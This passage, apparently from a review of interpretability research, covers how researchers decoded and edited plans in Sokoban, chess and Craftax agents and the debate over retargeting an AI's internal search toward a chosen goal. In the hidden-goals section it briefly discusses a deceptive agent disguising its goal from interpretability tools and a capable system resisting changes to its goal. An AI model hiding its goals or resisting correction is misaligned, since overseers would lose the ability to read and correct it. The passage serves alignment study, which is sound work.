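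Most squares in most levels have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be correct. The team therefore used macro F1, which scores each label on the squares the probe gets right, misses or mislabels, and then gives all five labels equal weight. By this measure, the probes beat the baseline probes trained on the board. Letting a probe see a 3×3 patch of activations instead of a single square barely raised its score, although the larger patch helped the baseline probes a great deal. So the network seems to store its predictions about a square in the activations at that square.

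The arrows usually join into paths that lead boxes to targets, though a necessary arrow is sometimes missing. Over the first few ticks, paths grow outwards from several boxes and targets at once. In some levels a short route appears first but turns out to be blocked, and a longer one replaces it. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. These are selected examples, and the team calls this part of its evidence qualitative.

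### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built levels that can be solved by a short route or a long one, then edited the agent's activations to make it take the long one. In one set, the agent can walk to the boxes by two paths, and in the other, it can push a box to its target by two routes. Each set has 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs.

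At every step, the team added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they also added the weights for the direction the agent needed to move, until it had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

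| Layer edited | Agent rerouted, probe vectors | Agent rerouted, random vectors | Box rerouted, probe vectors | Box rerouted, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors rerouted the agent surprisingly often, though their success had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points across the five sets of vectors. The edit disturbs squares on the short path at every step, and some arbitrary disturbances may be enough to steer the agent away from it. The probe vectors are still much more reliable. For boxes, the evidence is strongest in the third layer and weakest in the first, where the gap between probe and random vectors is 25 points and the random baseline has a standard deviation of 14.

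Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar edit in 2024 on hard levels from the standard benchmark. They didn't add a fixed vector. They made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) × p/|p|²

Here h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weights for the wanted direction. If the score h·p is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises the score by 18. If the score is already above 30, nothing changes. Editing the box plan changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the figure was 82.5 per cent. Editing the plan for the agent's own path worked in 7.1 and 20.7 per cent of cases, respectively.

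So the almost complete control over the agent's path in the hand-built levels did not carry over to hard ones. The tests differ, since Bush and colleagues edited several squares and judged the whole route, while the 2024 test covered one action. But the levels probably matter too, because both routes solve a hand-built level, whereas most alternatives to the agent's plan in a hard level are mistakes.

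### Extra time and better plans

In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The plan they decoded after each tick matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. They also examined the network at intervals during the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the two concepts were well formed in its final layer. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because many things improve together during training.

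The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues helps explain why extra thinking time is useful. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 per cent. On the levels it solved only with these steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which sometimes blocked the rest of the solution. Their probes could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance, so the plan covers much more than the next push.

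The agent also sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step costs reward. It does this mostly early in a level. The decoded plan improves by 0.96 points of F1 per step while the agent is circling, compared with 0.60 at matched steps when it isn't. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These versions stood still more often and spent about the same total time in cycles. These results are good evidence that training taught the agent to give up a little reward for more time to compute.

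### Channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan can be read directly from the network's hidden state, without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and found that many stand for movement in a single direction. In a "box down" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it down.

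The researchers assigned 20 channels to box movements and 10 to the agent's movements, and found 29 more that combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, and eight hold the agent's next move. The researchers left the last 21 unlabelled because they could find no clear pattern in them.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the period from ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one has happened, and then the later push moves to a short-term channel.

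To test the labels, the team set a group's remembered values to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent for the path channels and by 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The path group is larger, so they also zeroed 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3 per cent. The agent still solved many levels without its remembered plan, perhaps because nine layers are enough to rebuild a short plan at every move. The 10.5 per cent loss is small but not negligible, and it doesn't show how much the 21 unlabelled channels matter, since the team tested them together with channels that help choose the next move.

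The team also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that had the intended effect |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels active at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
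| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

We can learn little about planning from the two highest scores, because those channels sit just before the output and editing them is almost the same as choosing the move. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes scored lower because they also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive behaviour. The results for the agent's path support this, but the evidence for boxes is weak. The margins of error overlap, and the probe scores come from the earlier study's tests on hard levels.

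### How the network builds and prunes a plan

Once the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could read the weights that connect those channels. A plan starts when weights applied to the image of the board place positive values next to boxes and targets. Then the kernels (a convolutional layer's filters) extend it.

The kernels extend plans according to the rules of the game. If the agent pushes a box to the right, the box lands one square further right, where the agent could push it again, so a forward kernel copies a high value in a "box right" channel to the next square on the right. Backward kernels extend plans from a target. A box that arrives by moving right must have come from the left, so a backward kernel copies the value one square to the left. Other kernels make plans turn corners, for example by passing activation from a "box down" channel to a "box right" channel.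 These have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a plan tends to go straight until something stops it. These weights contain part of a model of the environment, although nobody gave the network one.

Obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The kernels that extend a plan also carry these values back along it, which erases the steps that led to the obstacle. In a 20×20 level that the team traced, a path growing backwards from the target reached a square where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, followed a corridor and hit a wall. Negative values spread back to the junction and weakened that branch, and the other branch then grew and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

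They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a plan had lost more than half its strength beside a square with a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the plan in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The team suggests that the short-term figure is lower because those channels also use negative values to choose between routes. When two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that cause this suppression left both routes active.

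After the original analysis of one trained network, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more that started from different random seeds, using an automatic method to label their channels. All four had long-term and short-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. This makes the structure unlikely to be an accident of one run. It is less certain that the parts work together in exactly the same way, since the comparison looked at channels and weights and did not repeat the ablations. All five networks also share a design. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

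### Making plans reach further

Understanding the kernels let the team repair a failure on larger boards. They had replaced the network's last stage, which accepts only 10×10 boards, with a small probe that reads off the next move. The rest of the network could then play on larger boards, but it failed on some simple levels that needed long paths. In a zigzag level, for instance, it succeeded on boards up to 15×15 and failed on every larger one. It failed because the activations in the path channels faded as the plan grew longer.

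A toy calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If each extension kept 90 per cent of the previous square's activation, 21 per cent would remain after 15 squares and 1.5 per cent after 40. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 would turn 0.9 into 1.08, so the signal would no longer fade. (In the real network, gates limit how large it can become.)

As expected, scaling up the kernels that maintain the hidden state by a factor of 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a winding level at 40×40. Taufeeque and colleagues give the factor as 1.4 in their main text, but their appendix attributes the 40×40 solution to 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on a 40×40 board, with its activations changing chaotically. The appendix is more detailed, so 1.2 is probably the correct figure. The edit made the network better at its existing task without changing the task.

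### The plan changes and the aim stays

All of the successful edits change how the agent puts boxes on targets. Even in the experiments by Bush and colleagues, a successful edit made the agent solve the level by a worse route. The plan is in activations that a person can read and overwrite, but the aim appears to be built into the weights that start paths at boxes and targets, join them and stop them at the right squares. Nobody in these studies replaced that aim with another.

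The 2024 study found that once the researchers stopped pushing the agent towards an inferior plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Edits to the box plan also tended to fail when they would have left a box obviously stuck. The researchers suggest that their edits, which covered only the current square, left contradictory information elsewhere and caused the network to malfunction, so these results may not mean that a protected aim is correcting the plan. The recovery still matters for predicting later behaviour from the plan, because the network can recompute the plan at any step.

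Researchers disagree about how far this process counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network didn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, after finding no internal record of each plan's value. By 2025, most of the same team was describing a value function in the path channels, where positive activation spreads from targets, negative activation spreads from obstacles, and the network selects the stronger path. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned during training to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning.

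The newer account has much better evidence for competing paths, but the value it describes is odd. The reward in training falls by 0.1 with every step, so a true estimate of value should favour shorter paths. In one test, the team started the network with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path because its activation arrived more strongly. When the team left the longer path three squares short, the shorter one won. The network therefore prefers short paths because they usually connect first, and it seems to have no separate number for length.

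This makes the network a search in a loose sense, since it builds alternatives and selects among them. But it is a poor fit for proposals to retarget an internal search, because those need a criterion that a person can take out and replace, and this network's criterion seems to lie in the same weights that build the paths. Editing the channels that mark the targets could perhaps fool the agent about which squares are targets, but, as with the false cheese in the maze, the agent would still be trying to put boxes on targets.

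### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have also found evidence of internal planning in a much larger network built to win games. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an ordinary search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the search program and studied only the 109-million-parameter network that proposes moves. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version does not.

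Each puzzle has one winning line, which begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. The researchers replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly changed version of the position. In the tenth layer, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. A probe identified that square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands.

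Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, so they claim only look-ahead, not search. Cruz (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move in a line, counting both players' moves, though the evidence at that distance was weak. He also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one.

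A plan of this kind may still fail to determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out what Leela's network would play if its computation ended after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the favourite at an intermediate layer but not at the end, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles chosen by similar criteria. The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it got wrong. It represented the later moves of the winning line, and disrupting that information made the correct first move less likely. Someone who had read the winning line from the network's activations would therefore have predicted the wrong move.

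In 63.4 per cent of these puzzles, the network still favoured the correct move just before its last processing step, then overrode it. Most of the winning lines involved giving up a piece, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they steered the network's late layers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles in which it had previously abandoned the correct move.

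This supports their explanation, although the steering may have done more than remove an override. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that the original network had not solved at any layer. Chess puzzles reward bold moves, so a general push towards bolder play would help with both groups. The steered network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that the original had solved.

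## Retargeting an internal search: the proposal and the objections

The edits to the Sokoban agent changed its plans but not its aim. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that people could replace the aim itself in a more capable system. He called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would first find the system's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, then find the process that turns goals into plans, and finally rewire that process to plan for the chosen concept.

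The argument has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable system contains a general-purpose search, which can make plans for many different goals.
2. That search takes its goal as a separate input, so someone can change the goal and leave the rest in place.
3. The system has an internal concept of what people want it to pursue.
4. Interpretability tools can find the search and the concept, and connect them.

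Wentworth treats the two claims about search as one assumption and takes very good interpretability tools as given. If all four premises hold, people can set the system's goal directly instead of hoping that training instilled the right one.

Alignment researchers call the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the intended goal *inner alignment*, and the problem of choosing a goal worth pursuing *outer alignment*. The maze agent is a failure of inner alignment, because it was rewarded for reaching the cheese but learned to head for the corner. Wentworth claims that retargeting would completely solve inner alignment. He accepts that it leaves outer alignment unsolved, and he wouldn't want to try it on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He offers it as a baseline to compare with more complicated schemes.

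### What counts as a general-purpose search

The word "search" confused many readers, who took it to mean listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, clarified the term a few days later in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). A general-purpose search takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition leaves open how the search finds the plan. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment that a standard formula for fitting a line to data might then count as a search. He would reserve the word for procedures that weigh proposals, which is closer to the criterion Bush and colleagues used for planning.

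Wentworth's example is someone planning a trip to the grocery store. There are plenty of shops, so the choice of shop can wait. The calendar is nearly full, so the person finds a free slot first, then notices that frozen food has to go straight home and moves the trip to the end of the day. The person solves smaller problems one at a time, starting with the tightest constraint, and never compares complete plans.

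Search algorithms in computer science also work on smaller problems. A* is a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route. At each step it extends the partial route with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the length of the route so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. In a maze, h can be the straight-line distance to the exit. Suppose one route has taken 6 steps and ended 4 squares from the exit, while another has taken 3 steps and ended 9 squares away. Their totals are 10 and 12, so A* extends the six-step route.

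The straight-line estimate comes from a general method called relaxation. You drop some of the problem's constraints (here, the walls), solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the original one. The method works for any exit and for many other problems, so a system that had learned it could produce new heuristics whenever its goal changed.

Wentworth gives several reasons why training might produce such a search. He expects training to find compact solutions more easily because they leave more of a network's parameters free to vary, and on varied tasks one general planner takes up less room than many specialised ones. A planner that splits problems up also has to call itself repeatedly with new goals. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it might first plan the drive to Sacramento. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, added that agents often meet situations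 they couldn't have memorised, where only a general method will help.

Ivan Vendrov had earlier argued that training doesn't select for inner search, but this post moved him substantially towards expecting it. He still rejected the argument from compactness. If trained networks were so compact, he reasoned, people should be able to shrink a large language model to a tenth of its size or less, but he saw performance collapse after about a halving. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even if only half of the directions in which the parameters can vary made no difference, that would already strongly favour simple solutions. Vendrov also thought the argument from recursion applied only to networks that feed their output back in, unlike the transformers behind most language models. A language model that writes out its reasoning does feed its output back in, though, so this restriction may matter less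 than it seemed to in 2022.

The Sokoban network is a search under Wentworth's definition only if different arrangements of boxes and targets count as "a fairly broad range" of goals. The maze experiments found no sign that the agent compares routes. Neither result is strong evidence against the first premise, because each network trained on a single kind of task and Wentworth's argument depends on varied tasks. Existing searches could also go unrecognized. According to *Searching for Search* (2022), nobody has a good picture of which algorithms networks learn, and search algorithms may be far more varied than the textbook examples, so tools that look for something like A* could miss other kinds.

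### Heuristics tuned to one goal

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted the first premise in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He thought it was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by rather weak arguments. He also expected training to select strongly for efficiency, and considering plans takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it has to rely mostly on heuristics. If those heuristics suit only one goal, changing the goal means replacing them too, and Shah saw no clear way to do that, even for someone who knew exactly which goal they wanted.

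Wentworth answered that relaxation generates heuristics automatically, and that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time does well to look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

The disagreement depends partly on how a system stores its estimates. If h is a formula that takes the exit's position as an input, then moving the exit updates every estimate and A* works as well as before. Training might instead fill in a table of distances to one particular exit, which is quick to consult but misleading once the exit moves. Shah asked why training wouldn't build in such shortcuts if the system only ever has one goal.

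Mark Xu made a similar objection with the chess engine Stockfish, which combines a search with specialised ways of judging which moves are likely to win. Suppose someone retargeted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Its methods for spotting winning moves would be no use, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. (Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. Keeping as many pawns as possible until the end would make the same point.)

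Xu thought general algorithms would perform worse by a large factor, and compared random sorting with quicksort. Randomly shuffling 20 items until they are in order takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average, while quicksort needs fewer than 100 comparisons. This shows how much an algorithm gains from using the structure of a problem, but quicksort is a poor example of Xu's point because it is easy to retarget. It can sort people by age or by name, depending only on the comparison you supply, because it uses structure that every ordering shares. Stockfish's endgame tables are a better example, since they hold only facts about winning.

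One commenter replied to Xu that the general systems that pose most of the risk wouldn't be highly specialised. Another expected retargeted systems to pursue human values inefficiently but well enough, as long as they didn't have to compete with unmodified ones. Xu thought that even moderate competition would matter, and that the gap between the two might resemble the one between modern deep learning and the methods it replaced. Nobody in the exchange had measured how much performance a learned planner loses when its goal changes. The Sokoban network would be a reasonable place to measure this. Its kernels encode how boxes move, which should be useful for any goal about where boxes end up, but they also extend paths from the targets, which is useful only for the goal it was trained on.

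### Who proposes the plans

Shah's other worry applies even if a system does compare plans. It might choose the best of ten plans or a million, but most of the work goes into generating them. With a new criterion, the system would only choose the best of a set that another part of it had generated for the old goal.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the plans' scores under the new goal follow a bell curve. The best of ten plans will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. But if the plans are on average six standard deviations worse than those from a generator built for the new goal, the best of the million will still be worse than an average plan from that generator.

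Shah and Wentworth found that they had been picturing different systems. Shah imagined a single large search with one fixed goal. Wentworth meant a system that calls a search as a subroutine and passes it new subgoals, with heuristics that are either generated inside the subroutine or general enough for any goal. Shah then asked how retargeting would work, since some other part of such a system must decide what to search for. Shah argued that if people could replace that part with a fixed goal and lose nothing, training could have done the same and fixed the goal as "reward". Wentworth replied that only the outermost call should change. The system would still set its own subgoals, but all of them would serve the target people had chosen.

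Shah accepted this as a plausible design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role. The chess network gives some support for his expectation. Late in its computation, a preference for quiet moves sometimes overrode a winning line the network had already represented, and changing the goal of its look-ahead would not have removed that preference.

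They also disagreed about whether people could be retargeted. Shah doubted that anyone could easily do this to an adult, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He cited a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He argued that because people can work out how to do arbitrary tasks like these, they must have a planner that accepts arbitrary goals. He conceded that most people act mostly on habit and don't use this planner much.

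A commenter under Wentworth's year-end post, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), argued that this evidence covers only short periods. A century or so of research might make it possible to edit someone to work on a maths problem for ten minutes, but it wouldn't follow that a whole mind has a slot where someone could write its ultimate goal. The commenter imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years, edited at the start to work on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later that person would wonder why they were doing this. An edit that stopped them wondering would probably damage their thinking, because a mathematician needs to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. Another commenter was more hopeful, because people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and the resulting plans are not much worse than their usual ones. An edit might therefore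 start that kind of reasoning and keep it going. After some hours of thought, the sceptic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, if one could accept losing about nine tenths of the person's full effort.

The sceptic also considered planting a false memory of a solemn promise. Few people, if any, could keep such a strange promise for life, and those who could might as well actually make it. The commenter doubted that an AI system would have any machinery for keeping promises unless its makers had trained it as a social being.

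The distinction between a borrowed goal and an ultimate one weakens the case for the second premise more than the argument about heuristics does. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes retargeting as finding a component that works like a utility function and replacing calls to it with calls to "user values". In the Sokoban network, the positions of the targets are close to being a separate input, but the preference for putting boxes on them is not. Edits to the maze agent also changed where the cheese appeared to be, but not the agent's rule for choosing between the cheese and the corner.

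### Imperfect tools and hidden goals

Retargeting needs tools that can locate both the search and the concept. Shah preferred schemes that still gain something from weaker tools. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if the tools could show only whether particular neurons were active, one debater could use them to point out that the other seemed to be thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because a goal can't be partly rewired. Wentworth agreed that they disagreed about this and about whether a retargetable search exists.

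For now, this objection looks right. The maze team traced the cheese's position through eleven channels and still couldn't account for all of the agent's attraction to it. Even in the tiny Sokoban network, careful analysis left 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled.

Evan Murphy, another participant in the discussion, suggested a use for tools that can read a goal but not rewrite it. If researchers found the wrong goal, they could restart training with different settings and repeat this until they found the right one. This requires less capable tools than rewiring does, though training large models several times is expensive. Retraining until the detector shows a good goal also adds the risk of ending up with a system whose bad goal the detector misses.

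One commenter pointed out that a deceptive agent would try to disguise its goal, so retargeting would require tools that no such agent could fool. The usual reply is to run the tools from the start of training, so that researchers see a goal before the system is capable enough to hide it. Another commenter thought that a sufficiently advanced system would resist changes to its goal, so a system given the right goal early would keep it. Wentworth had already suggested retargeting repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming. All of this assumes that the tools can recognise half-formed searches and concepts, which is harder than recognising finished ones. The maze and Sokoban agents don't show whether the tools would work on a deceptive system, since neither agent had any reason to hide anything from the researchers.

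### Pointing at a concept

The third premise rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds in the same environment will develop much the same concepts. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time the only useful facts left are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Any observer would need those three quantities to predict how the gas behaves. If "what the user intends" summarised human behaviour as well as energy summarises a gas, a capable system would probably have a concept of it.

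Wentworth doubted that researchers would find the right concept ready to use. He expected that they would have to write the target in the system's own terms, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He also warned that a target may stop working if the system later changes the concepts it uses to represent the world.

A learned concept need only be as precise as training required, and later critics saw this as the proposal's main weakness. Someone in the eighteenth century might ask whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. "Soul" roughly picks out something they care about, but no fact about souls will settle the question. A system aimed at a similarly rough concept might behave well for a while, but as it learned more, the concept could develop in several directions, and the edit would not determine which was right. Retargeting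 does not improve the system's understanding, so the target can be no better than the existing concept. One proposed remedy is to make the intended target part of the training signal, so that the concept sharpens as the system's abilities grow. But that gives up much of the proposal's appeal, which was to set the goal without relying on training to instil it.

The cheese-tracking channels are a small example of the same problem, since nothing in training required the network to distinguish cheese from other yellow patches. Someone who made that concept a more capable agent's goal would learn what the concept covered only when the agent encountered something else yellow.

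Human values may be an especially hard case. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so a different kind of mind might have no natural use for them. Another thought that building a system like a human brain would make it more likely to have such concepts, but would not help with pointing at them.

Wentworth has kept the proposal and put most of his effort into this part. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), the last step before success was to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then retarget the search. He also recalled that in an earlier post he had given only about a 10 per cent chance to the simpler hope that systems would learn human concepts and ordinary reward training would then be enough. At the end of 2025, retargeting was still the final step of what he called a "median plan",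 one of many possible routes. He described natural abstraction as the most robust bottleneck and said he was looking for the next foothold. His work so far had dealt mostly with which information is worth summarising, as in the gas. He called the question of how a trained network represents such summaries "much more wide open". By his own account, then, neither the existence of the concepts nor the means of finding them is yet secure.

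### Systems built with a separate value component

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in the same 2022 discussion that the proposal doesn't need a search to emerge from training, because programmers could build one in. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model of the world, and a separate component assigns a value to the situations or ideas the model represents. The system then chooses plans that lead to high values. Researchers could look for a concept in the world model and set its value high, low or neutral by hand.

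This design makes the second premise true by construction, at least for the choices that pass through the value component. In the CoinRun network, the critic's estimates did not decide the moves. A system with a built-in search may still act partly on learned habits. MuZero uses a learned policy to suggest which moves its search should examine, so Shah's worry about where plans come from still applies. Developers would also have to choose this design, because an ordinary language model has no component that its makers set aside for values.

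Byrnes listed several open problems. Someone must decide which values to attach to which concepts. The system must also get safely through the period before it has learned the concepts that people want it to pursue. He called another difficulty the first-person problem. Showing a network pictures of theft might reveal its concept of theft, but no picture shows the network that it is about to steal. An intention may therefore be harder to find than a concept of the same act, which would also make it harder to read whether an agent means to keep its word.

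His remaining problem, which he calls concept extrapolation, is what happens to a concept when the system learns something new or considers a plan unlike anything it has seen. It was still on his research agenda in December 2025, according to a review of his year's work narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025).

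## Agents without a single stored goal: heuristics and goal-specific weights

Wentworth's proposal requires a network that plans towards a goal and stores that goal separately. Thomas Bush, the first author of the Sokoban probing study, looked for such a goal in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. He describes this work on a project page, *Searching for Goals*, and in a forum post with nearly the same text, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. Neither is a reviewed paper, and Bush calls the research preliminary in the post. The project page is unsigned and undated, but it is on Bush's own website and cites papers from 2025, so it dates from that year or later.

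Bush chose Craftax because it seemed likely to encourage long-range planning. The game has no single end goal. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of many achievements, and some achievements depend on others. A pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations, and Bush trained it for a billion steps.

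He first tried the probes described earlier, using them to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. They did no better than their baselines, and he could not use them to steer the agent.

### Grafting weights from a retrained copy

Bush then turned to the weights. Panigrahi and others had fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a new task) and then copied a small share of the changed weights into the original, which recovered much of the improvement. Bush tried the same with goals:

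1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one that pays only for killing cows. Penalise changes to the weights, so that most of them barely move.
2. Rank the weights by how far they moved.
3. Copy the top few into the original agent and leave its other weights alone.
4. Let the patched agent play 1,000 episodes under the new reward, and compare its score with those of the original and the fine-tuned copy.

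Suppose a network has four weights, (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8), and fine-tuning changes them to (0.5, −0.3, 0.21, 0.7). The second weight moved by 0.7 and the others by 0.1 or less. Grafting the 25 per cent of weights that moved most copies only the second weight into the original network, which gives (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.8).

Bush used rewards for twelve tasks: hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; making torches or arrows; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; and placing stone on water or lava. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned one.

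This falls short of retargeting in Wentworth's sense, since someone had to train a copy on the new goal first. Few weights change partly because the penalty pushes training towards solutions that alter few of them. The result therefore shows that a small change is enough, but not that the original training had stored a goal in those weights.

To see whether the grafted weights belong to particular goals, Bush compared the 25,000 weights that moved most under each reward. The lists for hunting zombies and skeletons overlapped a lot, which makes sense because both tasks involve exploring, surviving and fighting. He also fine-tuned the agent on each reward five times, with a different environment seed each time, and found significant overlap among all five lists. If the lists were random, we would expect about 0.00002 weights to appear on all five (5,000,000 × 0.005⁵).

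Overlap above chance is weak evidence here, though. All five runs started from the same agent, and some weights may move a lot in any fine-tuning because they affect many outputs. A better test would be whether two runs on the same reward overlap more than two runs on different rewards. Bush's figures don't allow that comparison directly, because he counted weights shared by two lists in one case and by all five in the other.

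Grafting the weights for two goals at once gives better evidence. Where the two sets shared a weight, Bush used the average of the two values. The agent then usually pursued both goals, so the sets seem fairly separate.

Bush thinks the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that people can partly retarget, but no long-range reasoning that they could aim at a new goal. He calls the evidence from the weights inconclusive. The grafted weights might evaluate how well each action serves a goal, or they might only strengthen immediate associations, such as mining coal whenever coal is near. He thinks the second explanation is more likely. The scores don't distinguish between the two, because the agent would gather more coal either way.

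The choice of rewards also limits what the result shows. Ten of the twelve tasks earned a reward the first time the agent did them in normal play, and placing stone on water or lava helps it get around. Each graft may therefore have strengthened something the agent could already do. Bush concludes that the agent has separate sets of weights for goals it acquired in training, and he sees no clear way to use the method for an arbitrary new goal.

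### Shard theory

Bush compares these associations to shards, the situation-triggered influences that give shard theory its name. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who later supervised the maze project, set out the theory in September 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of someone whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke, so the person becomes more inclined to have such thoughts in similar situations.

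On this view, an agent trained by reward will have many such influences and no single goal behind them. A baby that has often drunk juice from a particular kind of bottle may reach for that kind of bottle whenever it sees one, and otherwise take no interest in juice. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied fits this view, but it also fits others.

Shards can be more than reflexes. In Pope and Turner's theory, most shards steer the agent toward things in its model of the world, such as juice rather than the sight of a bottle, and they influence a shared planner. *Shard Theory*, LessWrong's topic page, says large networks could contain shards sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. The theory therefore covers everything from the Craftax agent's reflexes to something like a committee of planners, which makes it hard to test. At the end of 2022 it had no precise definition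 of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

One objection is that training on a wide range of tasks should eliminate the separate rules. A substitute goal, such as the maze agent's corner, earns reward only while the training tasks are alike. Fewer substitutes work when the tasks vary, so an agent that represents what earns reward should outperform one that relies on a list of substitutes. Shard theorists also expect some consolidation, though their reason is that a shard that plans ahead can steer the agent away from situations that would activate competing shards, which then receive less reinforcement. On either argument, an agent could start with separate rules and later become more unified.

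### Many rules behind a readable board

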